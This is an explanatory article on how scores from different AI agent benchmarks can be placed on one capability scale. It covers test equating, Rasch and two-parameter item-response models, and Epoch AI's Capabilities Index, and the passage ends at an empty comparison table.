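# Putting scores from different AI agent benchmarks on one capability scale

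## Why scores from different agent task suites cannot be compared directly

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, combined with software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. This software, called a scaffold, passes the model's instructions to a terminal, browser or desktop, returns the result to the model, and repeats until the model stops or a limit runs out. Researchers test what an agent can do by running it on a task suite, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A published suite is called a benchmark. The agent's score is the share of tasks it completes or its average mark across them, and papers usually report it as a percentage.

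Percentages from different suites have no common unit, and several groups have tried to create one. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, place agents and tasks on the same scale. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each AI model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). METR, which tests how much AI systems can do on their own, estimates an agent's time horizon, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

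### Two similar percentages

Terminal-Bench 2.0 is a set of 89 command-line tasks on subjects including security, scientific computing and games. An agent either solves a task or fails it, and the score is the share solved. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 21 (58.33%) of the 36 tasks the study set aside for development.

OSWorld 2.0 covers work on a desktop computer. It has 108 workflows, and the median one takes a person about 1.6 hours, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a score of 53.3% on this suite for Qwen-CUA-Max, the larger of its two models.

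The two scores are close but not directly comparable, because Qwen-CUA-Max's 53.3% includes partial credit, while GPT-5.5 got no credit for unfinished terminal tasks. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan et al., 2026) divides each task into checkpoints, 27.25 on average, and awards marks for those that the computer's final state satisfies. Qwen-CUA-Max completed only 21.2% of the tasks in full, but it earned about 41% of the marks on average on the rest.

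Even the two suites that share the OSWorld name use different scoring rules. The original uses pass/fail scoring, and its successor gives partial credit. Yuan and colleagues point out that pass/fail scoring gives the same zero to an agent that makes no progress and to one that does nearly everything but misses a final verification step. They consider it adequate for the original's short tasks but too coarse for the successor's long ones.

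The number of tasks used to calculate a score also varies. *RSIAgent* (2026) reports OSWorld 2.0 results on an 82-task subset that runs offline, and counts one of those tasks as zero because its setup failed. An agent that completes 20 of the 82 tasks scores 24%. If it completed no others in the full set of 108, it would score under 19%.

Task suites also limit effort in different ways. In the original OSWorld, as *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes it, each attempt can last at most a fixed number of steps. Terminal-Bench 2.1 instead limits the clock time for each task, and *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) notes that programs in the terminal keep running while the agent deliberates. A model that thinks slowly but takes few steps would therefore do better under a step limit than under a time limit. Such effects can be large. On OSWorld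 2.0, the smaller Qwen-CUA model averaged 219 steps per task and the larger one 207, but the smaller model wrote about 245,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) against 135,000. A tight token limit would hurt the smaller model much more, while a step limit would barely separate them.

Finally, a score depends on both the model and its scaffold. Developers have tuned many scaffolds to the habits of particular models, especially where one company makes both. According to *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026), this is why the Terminal-Bench team wrote a deliberately plain scaffold, Terminus-2, for comparing models. The team calls a task "hard" if leading models running in Terminus-2 solve it less than a third of the time on average, so the label is relative to one scaffold and one generation of AI models. In *A Rosetta Stone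 for AI Benchmarks*, which sets out the method behind the ECI, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) report that the scores they took from outside sources generally used different scaffolds for different models on the same benchmark.

### What a conversion has to deliver

People convert scores to estimate how an agent tested on one suite would do on another. *Technical Aspects of Links* (1999), from the US National Research Council's study of linking school tests, gives a standard for such estimates, which is whether you would interpret results on test B inferred from test A the same way as real results on test B.

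A conversion must also rank agents in the same order whichever suite is used, and no formula can guarantee this. Suppose agent P scores 60% and agent Q 40% on a terminal suite, while P scores 25% and Q 35% on a desktop suite. Any rule that converts higher scores into higher ability will rank P above Q on the terminal suite and Q above P on the desktop suite. If these gaps are not noise, a single number for each agent must misrepresent at least one of the results.

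The usual analogy is converting temperatures. Going from Celsius to Fahrenheit takes a multiplier and an offset, which you can work out from two temperatures known on both scales, such as the freezing and boiling points of water. Task suites have no such shared reference points, so something else has to connect them.

Two suites can be linked through agents that attempt both, since each of those agents has a score on both suites. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) uses this kind of link to join subsets of questions. The same AI models answer every subset, and the method adjusts each subset's scale until the models' performance patterns match. Epoch's index also relies on shared AI models, but it uses whole benchmarks instead of single questions.

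Two suites may be linked by shared tasks. One group of agents attempts suite A and another attempts suite B, but both also attempt a common set of tasks, which testing experts call an anchor. The groups' results on the anchor show how far they differ in ability, and any remaining difference between their scores on A and B comes from the suites. The National Research Council requires the anchor to have the same content as the tests it joins, and it is not obvious what task could represent both a terminal suite and a desktop suite. Item-response models can link suites through shared tasks or shared agents.

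Scores from two suites can also be linked through an outside quantity that people can measure for any task in either suite. METR uses the time humans take to complete a task. No agent then has to attempt both suites, but the conversion relies on the assumption that an hour of human work is about as hard for an agent in one suite as in the other.

### Equating, and weaker kinds of linking

Schools and testing companies faced this problem long before anyone tested AI agents. They use the word *equating* only for linking scores between versions of a single test, such as the forms of the SAT that American college applicants take on different dates. Test makers write the forms to one blueprint, and a small statistical adjustment removes accidental differences in difficulty. Other forms of linking are weaker. Mislevy (1992), in *Linking Educational Assessments*, warned against the belief that statistical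 methods can make all tests comparable. Linn (1993), in *Linking Results of Distinct Assessments*, distinguished five types of linking by what each requires and what comparisons it supports.

The National Research Council distinguishes four ways of linking test scores. The strongest is *equating*, followed by *calibration*, which links tests that cover the same domain but differ in length or statistical properties. *Projection* predicts scores on one test from scores on another, even if the two tests measure different things. *Moderation*, the weakest, aligns tests with different blueprints and different takers, either by matching score distributions or by human judgement, and supports only very general comparisons.

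A little arithmetic shows why it matters which of these one is doing. In its simplest form, equating gives the scores on test X the same average and the same spread as those on test Y:

y = mean(Y) + [spread(Y) / spread(X)] × [x − mean(X)]

Linear equating matches scores that are the same number of standard deviations from the mean of their test. Projection instead predicts a score on one test from a score on the other, which means multiplying that distance from the mean by the correlation between the tests. Suppose test X has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, test Y has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of 10, and the correlation is 0.8. A score of 70 on X equates to 40 on Y, and 40 on Y equates back to 70. Projection turns the 70 into 38, and projecting the 38 back gives about 63. Projection cannot provide a common scale because it pulls scores towards the mean in both directions.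 *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) explains that the two procedures agree only when the correlation is perfect. A single scale for agents can therefore predict their scores on another suite only as well as the correlation between the suites allows.

Moses gives six conditions for true equating:

- Both tests measure the same construct, that is, the same underlying skill or knowledge.
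- Test takers sit both under the same conditions: the same instructions, timing, scoring and aids.
- Both tests are highly reliable, and equally so, which means that their scores contain little random error and about the same amount of it.
- At every level of ability, it makes no difference to a test taker which test they take.
- The conversion comes out the same whichever population one uses to compute it.
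- The conversion from X to Y is the exact reverse of the conversion from Y to X.

Nobody designed agent suites to meet these conditions. Only the last is easy to meet, because anyone can choose a reversible formula. Terminal work and desktop work would ordinarily count as different constructs, and the clock limits, step limits and scaffolds described above violate the condition on timing and aids.

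Suites differ in reliability partly because they differ in size. If tasks are treated as independent draws from a larger pool, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks and about 2.6 on the original OSWorld's 369. A weak candidate has a better chance of a lucky high score on a less reliable test, as the National Research Council points out, so a developer with a weak agent could benefit from choosing small suites. Adding tasks would not remove every error. Test theory treats a test taker's errors as random, but *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (Jo and Wilson, 2026) argues that AI systems err systematically, depending on the phrasing of a question, the model's settings and the surrounding context. If every task in a suite uses the same phrasing and format, the resulting error is present in every run.

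The condition on populations is the most worrying. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) points out that when two tests are not equatable, the function linking them may change from one group of test takers to another, and it proposes measures of that change. Here the populations are AI models from different developers or generations. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025), a position paper, gives the example of a model with extra training on legal questions. The model's average on a broad benchmark rises although it may be much worse at chemistry, and the paper concludes that one cannot assume a benchmark measures the same thing in two different models. A conversion fitted on one developer's agents could therefore be wrong for another's. Collecting more scores of the same kind would not help with this problem. More data make a link more accurate,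 but its consistency across groups depends on the tests themselves, according to the National Academies' *Coming to Terms*, the interim report of the 1999 study.

### How much the experience of schools should discourage

Attempts to link different school tests have had discouraging results. In the early 1970s, the Anchor Test Study linked eight American reading tests at a cost of about a million dollars, with some 200,000 pupils in one of its phases. The links were similar for boys and girls but differed across racial groups, and the results were out of date when published because the tests had changed. In the late 1990s, Congress asked the National Research Council whether the country's commercial and state tests could be put on one scale. The Council concluded that this was not feasible, and that reducing the number of tests would not help much unless the remaining ones were very similar.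 It also noted that one can often calculate a link between tests even when the link is misleading. For example, a formula could link a reading test to a mathematics test, but the resulting scores would be ambiguous.

The Council's verdict applies only partly to AI agents, because it concerned the scores of individual pupils, and links between tests were more accurate for averages. One study in North Carolina predicted statewide results on the national test with modest error, but the link needed separate corrections for different ethnic groups, which made it unfit for individual pupils. By analogy, a rough conversion between agent suites should be more reliable for a trend across many AI models than for a claim about one agent. The most direct way to link two tests is to give both to the same people, but pupils tire, and the first test may give away answers to the second. Neither problem arises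 with a model that starts each task afresh, so researchers can in principle run every agent on every suite, if they can pay for it.

There are strong reasons to want a way to convert scores between benchmarks, because no single suite covers the range from early language models to current ones, and tracking a long-run trend means combining several. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their release, as Ho and colleagues observe, and then no longer separate strong models from stronger ones. A benchmark can also be too hard to separate weak models. GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much more capable.

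Judgements about autonomy need several suites because the work itself is varied. For long professional tasks on a computer alone, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* lists OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam, which has more than 1,000 expert-written tasks, and WeaveBench, whose 114 tasks mix graphical and command-line work. Judging how much an agent can do unattended means weighing such results against one another, which requires assumptions even without a statistical model. Jo and Wilson note that a plain average already assumes a theory of capability in which every question is equally informative. A reader who averages three suites by eye is also converting their scores to a common scale, but leaves the assumptions unstated.

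## Item-response models, which place agents and tasks on one line

Unlike a plain average, an item-response model accounts for task difficulty. This statistical model gives each agent one number for its ability and each task one number for its difficulty, and it predicts the agent's chance of success from the gap between them. Because abilities and difficulties lie on the same line, one can in principle compare two agents that never attempted the same suite.

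### The logistic formula

The simplest version starts from odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Give each agent a strength and each task a resistance, and suppose that the agent's odds on the task equal its strength divided by the task's resistance. If the strength is three times the resistance, the odds are three to one, or a 75% chance of success. Doubling the agent's strength doubles its odds on every task. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction:

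log[p / (1 − p)] = ability − difficulty

Here p is the chance of success, ability is the logarithm of the agent's strength and difficulty is the logarithm of the task's resistance. Solving for p gives the logistic formula:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published this model in 1960. It is usually called the Rasch model or the one-parameter model, since each task has only one number, its difficulty. When an agent's ability equals a task's difficulty, the agent has a 50% chance of success.

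In a Rasch model, if you subtract one agent's log-odds of success on a task from another's, the task's difficulty cancels and only the difference between their abilities remains. This difference is the same for every task, so results from any mixture of tasks can help estimate it.

The two-parameter model adds a slope for each task. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, a project that fits this model to several agent suites together, write it in log-odds form as

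log[p / (1 − p)] = slope × (ability − difficulty)

A task with a steep slope separates agents just below its difficulty from agents just above it. If the slope is zero, the task gives no information about ability. The table shows how the chance of success changes with the gap between ability and difficulty for two slopes.

| Ability minus difficulty | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
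| Slope 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| Slope 0.5 | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% | 82% |

Some papers instead write the right-hand side as slope × ability − b. The difficulty as defined here, the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time, is then b divided by the slope, not b itself.

### How researchers fit the numbers

Fitting the model estimates abilities and difficulties from a table with a row for each agent, a column for each task, and a success, a failure or a blank in each cell. For any proposed set of abilities and difficulties, the formula gives the probability of the result in each filled cell, and the product of these probabilities is the likelihood of the table. The estimates are the abilities and difficulties that maximize this likelihood. In a Rasch model, an agent's estimated ability is the value at which the predicted number of successes on the tasks it attempted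 equals the actual number. An agent that solves half of a set of tasks with difficulty 0 therefore gets an ability of 0, and one that solves half of a set with difficulty 2 gets an ability of 2.

This direct approach is fragile. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, point out that the likelihood depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. If an agent has few results and its ability is badly estimated, that error can push the estimated difficulties of its tasks in the wrong direction. A task that every agent fails is a worse problem, because raising its difficulty always improves the fit, so the best estimate is infinite. Most researchers therefore add a prior, a bell curve that makes extreme values unlikely, and estimate a range of plausible values for each ability and difficulty.

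The prior keeps the estimate finite, but the estimated difficulty of an unsolved task reflects the prior more than the task. Liu and colleagues considered such estimates unreliable, so they left out the tasks in Cybench, a set of security challenges, that none of their AI models solved. This is sensible, but it removes the hardest tasks from the scale.

A task gives the most information about an agent's ability when the agent has a 50% chance of solving it. The information from one attempt is slope² × p × (1 − p), where p is the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance on each of 89 tasks with slope 1, the standard error of its ability is about 0.2. If its chance is 95% on each, the standard error is about 0.5. A saturated suite therefore gives an imprecise estimate of a strong agent's ability, even though the agent's score looks precise.

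Data are simplest to fit when every agent attempts every task. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) gave eleven agents 250 software repositories with deliberately inserted security flaws. The agents had to find and repair the flaws without being told what or where they were, and each had four attempts per task. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, passed 67% of its attempts. The paper fitted a Rasch model to the results and refitted it 300 times on resampled data to see how much the estimates varied.

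The fitted abilities fall into three tiers. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted chance of success is 77% for the top tier of four agents, 61% for the middle tier and 42% for the bottom one. In log-odds, the top tier is about 1.5 units above the bottom. The fitted difficulty of 66 of the 250 tasks is above the ability of the strongest agent, with a range of 48 to 78 tasks across the refits. A pass rate cannot give this count, because it does not record which tasks the agents failed.

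### Why the zero and the unit are arbitrary

Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted probabilities stay the same too. The data therefore can't determine where zero is, and researchers have to choose it. Krsteski and Meyer set the average ability to zero, as do Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues. An ability of 0 then means average among the agents in that fit, so adding a dozen old, weak agents would raise the other agents' ability scores even though none of them had improved.

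The unit is just as arbitrary in the two-parameter model, because doubling every ability and difficulty and halving every slope leaves the predictions unchanged. The Rasch model sets every slope to 1, which is also a choice of unit. Each extra unit of ability then multiplies the odds of success by e, or about 2.7.

An ability of 1.2 in one fit can't be compared directly with an ability of 1.2 in another, and an ability of 2 is not twice an ability of 1. Like a temperature scale, an ability scale needs reference points to give its numbers meaning. Epoch AI's index fixes the scores of two AI models, while Liu and colleagues use the time people take to complete tasks.

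The zero point is a bigger problem when two suites share no agents and no tasks, because one can add 10 to all the agent and task numbers for only one suite without changing any prediction. Software with a prior will still rank all the agents together, but it does this by assuming that the two groups of agents are about equally good on average, which is what linking the suites was meant to determine.

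### One shared agent and an unknown slope

A small example shows how much a link can depend on assumptions. It treats each suite as one large task with its own difficulty and slope, as Epoch's index does with benchmarks. Giving suite X a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 fixes the scale's zero and unit. If agent A scores 50% on X and agent B scores 73%, then A's ability is 0 and B's is 1.

B also attempts suite Y and scores 27%. Agent C has attempted only Y, where it scores 50%. What would C score on X?

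C's ability must equal Y's difficulty, because it scores 50% there. B's score of 27% corresponds to log-odds of −1, so

slope of Y × (1 − difficulty of Y) = −1

This is one equation with two unknowns. If Y's slope is 1, its difficulty is 2, C's ability is also 2, and C's predicted score on X is 88%. If the slope is 0.5, the difficulty and C's ability are 3, and the prediction is 95%. Other slopes fit the three agents' scores equally well:

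| Assumed slope of Y | Ability of C | Predicted score of C on X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 2 | 88% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 95% |
| 0.25 | 5 | 99% |

Whether C succeeds 88% or 95% of the time matters a great deal to someone deciding how closely to supervise it, because C would fail 12% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. All the predictions are also extrapolations, because C is stronger than any agent that attempted X.

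A Rasch model sets every slope to 1, so it would give 88% without any warning. A slope of 1 is doubtful for a whole suite, even if every task in it has that slope, because mixing easy and hard tasks flattens the suite's curve. If half of a suite's tasks have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty 2, an agent of ability 0 scores 50% on average and an agent of ability 1 scores 61%. If every task had difficulty 0, the agent of ability 1 would score 73%.

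Fitting individual tasks handles this effect because the spread of difficulties comes from the data. But the analyst still has to assume that the tasks in Y have the same slopes as those in X, or estimate the slopes from agents that attempted both.

A second shared agent would help in theory. If A also attempted Y, its expected score would be 12% with a slope of 1 for Y and 18% with a slope of 0.5. But on a suite of 89 tasks, scores in that range have a standard error of nearly 4 points, so A's result could easily leave it unclear which slope is right. Reliable links need several shared agents that cover a wide range of ability.

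### What the models assume about agents

The formulas rest on four assumptions, whose plausibility depends on who is taking the test. All four cause some problems when the test-takers are agents.

**One ability number is enough.** The item-response model assumes that an agent has the same ability on a terminal, on a desktop and in a legal archive, and that two agents with the same ability have the same chance of success on any given task. Whether AI models have one general capability or several is a separate question. Even if they have one, the fitted number describes more than the AI model. Krsteski and Meyer note that it can also reflect the quality of the agent's scaffold and tools. In CWE-bench, if a safety filter makes a model decline a request, the attempt counts as a failure, so the fit treats a refusal the same as an inability to do the work.

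*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) replaces an agent's ability with the sum of two numbers, one for the AI model and one for the scaffold. This creates more links between leaderboards, which rarely list the same agents but often list the same AI models or scaffolds. It also assumes that a scaffold adds the same amount to every AI model it runs. Ge and colleagues warn that this may stop being true as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds.

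Item-response models assume that once you know an agent's ability and the tasks' difficulties, its result on one task doesn't help you predict its result on another. Liu and colleagues violate this assumption in their treatment of MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions. They split each competition into three tasks: whether the agent's entry is valid, whether it beats the median entry, and whether it wins a medal. These outcomes are linked, since an invalid entry cannot win a medal. The model therefore counts one entry as three independent pieces of evidence, and its estimates will appear more precise than they should.

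Repeated attempts at the same task raise a similar problem. In CWE-bench, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 have similar pass rates, 64% and 67%, so a Rasch model would predict that they have mixed results, passing some attempts and failing others, on a similar number of tasks. Astra had mixed results on 44 tasks and Opus on 66. That is a larger difference than chance would usually produce, and it suggests that Astra's attempts at a task tend to succeed or fail together. Four such attempts contain less information than the Rasch model assumes.

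The Rasch model assumes that tasks have the same order of difficulty for every agent. The two-parameter model allows the order to differ between weak and strong agents, but not between two agents of equal ability. For example, an agent of ability −1 has a 38% chance of success on a task with difficulty 0 and slope 0.5, and a 5% chance on a task with difficulty 0.5 and slope 2. An agent of ability 2 has a 73% chance on the first task and a 95% chance on the second.

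CWE-bench results give some reason to doubt this. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks at least once that GPT-6 Astra never solved, and Astra solved 17 at least once that Opus never solved. The leading agent also changes between classes of security weakness. Some of this must be noise, since each class has only 17 to 40 tasks and the top four agents are within three points of each other overall. Still, if strong agents differ in which security repairs they find hard, we should expect larger differences across suites that have less in common.

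**Results are missing for unrelated reasons.** Most tables of agent results have large gaps. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible combinations of AI model and task, and Krsteski and Meyer's counts imply about 13% for combinations of agent and task. One reason is cost. Ge and colleagues put the average price of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, at $350 to $500.

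A missing score does little harm if the developer skipped a hard suite because its agent had already done badly on suites with published scores, since the fit can take those scores into account. It does much more harm if the developer ran the suite and kept a poor score private. Suppose an agent of ability 0 attempts three 89-task suites of difficulty 0 and the developer publishes only the best score. That score will be about 54% on average, and the fit will put the agent's ability at nearly 0.2. Luck alone causes this error, which would be larger if the agent were better suited to one of the suites.

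Flawed tasks can also distort a fit. Krsteski and Meyer give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI audited. The auditors found that one task left out information an agent needed. Agents solved it only 9% of the time, and the fit gave it a difficulty of 2.58, higher than 90% of the tasks in the suite. The auditors cited another task as an example of contamination, meaning that AI models may have seen the solution in training. Agents solved that one 72% of the time, and the fit gave it a difficulty of −2.35. These examples show that fitted difficulty can reflect a badly written prompt or a leaked answer as well as how hard the work is, but two examples can't show how common such distortions are.

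### Fits that join several agent suites

CWE-bench is a single suite, so an item-response model fitted to it alone provides no way to convert its scores to another suite's. Several groups have fitted these models to many suites together.

Ge and colleagues tested their split between AI model and scaffold on four coding benchmarks. They measured predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. On SWE-bench Verified, they predicted results for AI models and scaffolds that had each appeared in the data, but not together. The AUC was 0.930, close to the 0.949 of a statistical model fitted to all the results.

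They did much worse on a benchmark left out of the fit, where they estimated the difficulty of tasks from features such as the problem description, the solution and the tests. The best AUC was 0.696 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 for GSO, a set of software optimisation tasks, while a model fitted to all the results reached about 0.91 on both. So it is fairly easy to predict how a new combination of familiar parts will do on a familiar suite, and much harder to place a new suite on the scale before any agent has attempted it.

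Krsteski and Meyer show that even these figures can make a method look better than it is. In their data, a model that gives every task the same difficulty still has an AUC of 0.715, because knowing which agents are strong is enough to predict many results.

Krsteski and Meyer fitted one Rasch model to 7,266 tasks and 502 agents, then used 5,230 of those tasks, from 17 benchmarks, and 497 of the agents for their main analysis. They wanted to predict which tasks within a benchmark are hard, so they removed differences between benchmarks by standardising the difficulties within each one, subtracting the benchmark's average and dividing by its spread. The standardised difficulties cannot serve as a common scale for converting one benchmark's scores into another's, because the average task in an easy function-calling benchmark and the average task in a research-engineering benchmark both have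 a difficulty of 0.

*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) has the largest fit of this kind, and it keeps the differences between benchmarks. It collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks and fitted a Rasch model to them. For each AI model and benchmark, it kept the scaffold with the best results, so one AI model's ability estimate may combine results from several agents. The resulting ranking correlates at 0.84 with Epoch's index across the 74 AI models that appear in both.

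They also fitted a two-parameter model, which ranked the AI models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99. This is reassuring about rankings, but slopes can still affect predicted failure rates, and a correlation between rankings cannot detect errors in those rates. In the example with agents A, B and C, C is the strongest whichever slope one assumes, yet its predicted failure rate on X more than doubles from one assumption to the other.

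Some of the links are also weak, because ten of the 30 benchmarks have results for only five agents. Krsteski and colleagues caution that abilities are comparable only between AI models that share enough benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of SWE-bench, but they treat the two as separate benchmarks and so don't use the shared tasks to link them.

Their legal benchmark, HarveyAI-Lab, has 1,000 long professional tasks, each with between 23 and 194 checks, and an agent succeeds only if its work passes every check. Agents passed about 29% of the checks on average but completed only 0.17% of their attempts. Five agents attempted each task once, so there were eight or nine successes in 5,000 attempts. Since the fit drops any task on which all the results are the same, it must drop more than 99% of the benchmark's tasks. Ge and colleagues mention item-response models that accept partial credit,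 which would keep some of the information from these tasks, but they did not use them.

### Average accuracy and fitted ability as theories of capability

Jo and Wilson's *Position* paper argues that fitted ability and average accuracy reflect different theories of capability. Average accuracy belongs to classical test theory, in which capability means average performance on a particular set of questions. In item-response theory, capability is a hidden quantity that produces the results, and the same number of correct answers can indicate different levels of it.

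Jo and Wilson tested seven open-weight language models on eight sets of questions, using both theories. The two theories ranked the models in mostly the same order but gave gaps of different sizes between them. One model had the same accuracy on two of the sets but a higher estimated ability on one, because that set was harder.

If every agent attempts every task, a Rasch model always ranks agents by their total successes, and the CWE-bench abilities do follow the order of the pass rates. The two theories can rank agents differently when tasks have different slopes, because a success on a steep task then counts for more, or when agents attempt different tasks, which is normal when comparing suites. Average accuracy is a good description of what an agent did on one suite, but it doesn't predict how the agent would do on a suite it never attempted. An item-response model does make such predictions,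 and we can check them.

In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) judge evaluation methods by such predictions. They ran 65 AI models on 109,564 questions from 27 benchmarks, which they divided into 163 sets. For each model left out of the fit, they used its answers to only 16 questions to predict its average score on 112 sets from which it had answered no questions. The mean error was under 7 percentage points with 16 questions and under 6 with 128.

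This is the best evidence here that converted scores can be useful, but the conditions were much easier than those in which people compare agents. In each trial, 55 other AI models had already answered all the questions, including those in the 112 sets. They connected the questions as agent B connects X and Y in the earlier example, so there was plenty of data for estimating the slopes. The statistical model also gave each AI model several ability numbers, and it predicted better than a version with only one. Most of the questions were short knowledge, mathematics or coding problems rather than long agent tasks, and the main analysis left out reasoning models. None of these studies ran a comparable test on agent suites, where 55 shared agents would be unusual and each attempt can take hours.

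## Epoch's index, which joins benchmarks through the models they share

Most of the fits described so far need a record of which agent passed which task, but leaderboards and developers often publish only an overall percentage. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) works from these percentages by treating each benchmark as one large task, as in the example with agents A, B and C. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can both have Elo ratings. The method reuses existing results, so it is cheap and can cover hundreds of AI models.

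### The two-parameter formula for a whole benchmark

The index uses the two-parameter formula, with the ECI in place of ability and an expected score on a benchmark in place of a chance of success on a task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (ECI − difficulty)))

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21.

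| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula, since going from 20% to 80% raises the log-odds by 2.77, and dividing that by the slope gives the number of points. So a gain of 10 percentage points near the middle of a benchmark's range means about 5 ECI points on WeirdML and about 2 on ARC-AGI.

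Ho and colleagues attribute a benchmark's slope to how widely its tasks vary in difficulty, as in the earlier example of a suite that mixed easy and hard tasks.

Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. In the formula, a 10-point rise multiplies the odds of success on ARC-AGI by about 8 and on WeirdML by about 2.2, wherever the AI model starts. This makes the points equal by definition, but it doesn't show that they are equal amounts of improvement in any other sense. A different curve would space the AI models differently. When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, the fit was about equally good. The straight line explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, and the S-shaped curve explained 86.4%.

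### The original fit of November 2025

Ho and colleagues began with 1,324 scores for 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. These fill about a fifth of the possible combinations, or roughly seven scores per AI model. They left out any AI model with three or fewer scores, since it would do little to connect benchmarks. They had to estimate one number for each AI model and two for each benchmark. Choosing a zero and a unit for the scale removes two of these, leaving 253 to estimate from the 1,324 scores.

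The team fits the model by least squares. Every ability and difficulty starts at 0 and every slope at 1, and the fitting adjusts them to minimize the sum of squared differences between the predicted and actual scores. A small penalty on large values keeps poorly measured numbers from becoming extreme. To fix the scale, the team gave WinoGrande, an old set of common-sense puzzles about sentences, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an ability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. The reported mean squared error implies that predicted scores are typically off by about 10 percentage points.

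The team also checked how much its choices mattered. The estimates changed little when it used a different reference benchmark. When it included AI models with fewer scores, most estimates stayed close, but more AI models got ability estimates that looked much too high or too low. In 100 repeated tests that dropped random benchmarks, the estimated yearly rise in ability barely changed. These checks support the broad pattern more than any single AI model's estimate.

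Google DeepMind, whose models the index rates, funded the paper, and some of its safety researchers co-wrote it. The index is an independent product to which Epoch has full rights, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and anyone can inspect the code.

### The Bayesian fit that replaced it

By mid-June 2026 Epoch had moved to a Bayesian fit, which estimates a range of plausible values for every number. The formula stayed the same, but the treatment of errors changed. Least squares counts a 5-point miss the same way whether the expected score is 50% or 97%, although near the top of the range 5 points can separate very different abilities. The newer fit assumes that scores scatter around the expected score in a beta distribution, a curve that can't go below 0 or above 1. Epoch AI gives each benchmark its own noise level and sets the scatter at

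standard deviation = 2 × noise × √[expected score × (1 − expected score)]

With a noise level of 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%, so a 5-point miss counts for more when the expected score is near 0% or 100%. A beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1, so Epoch changes scores of 0% and 100% to 0.1% and 99.9%. This is harmless if a zero reflects the AI model's actual ability, but a zero caused by a broken scaffold or a refusal will also count in the fit as strong evidence of low ability.

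The fit starts with very weak assumptions. Abilities and difficulties can lie anywhere between −50 and 50 on a preliminary scale, where the difficulties must sum to zero and the slopes must have a geometric mean of 1. The fit uses the data to estimate the noise level and how much the slopes typically vary. It uses no information about release dates, developers or computing power.

The computer then draws thousands of complete sets of abilities, difficulties and slopes, with the sets that fit the scores well turning up more often. It converts each set to the published scale using two anchor models:

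ECI = 130 + 20 × (ability − ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) / (ability of GPT-5 − ability of Claude 3.5 Sonnet)

An AI model's published ECI is its average across the sets, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always comes out at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval. Epoch's estimates of their abilities are still uncertain, and any error in the estimated distance between them shifts the other models' scores. For a model 12 points above GPT-5, a 10% error in that distance would shift the score by a little over one point.

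Epoch had to adapt its sampling method because ability, difficulty and slope are strongly correlated. In the default set-up, each of the four sampling runs needed about 12,000 draws. Using a short pilot run to learn the correlations cut this to 1,000 without changing the results. The correlations reflect the same kind of ambiguity that affected agent C's ability in the earlier example. The Bayesian fit doesn't remove this ambiguity, but its intervals widen to allow for it.

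Epoch has also made its rule for including AI models stricter. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for guessing and faulty questions. Once a model qualifies, Epoch keeps all its scores, including those near 0% and 100%.

The table shows how much the published numbers changed by comparing Ho and colleagues' estimates with those Epoch AI gave in early September 2026. Ho and colleagues' estimates are converted to the current scale by setting their values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 to 130 and 150.

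| AI model | November 2025, converted | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
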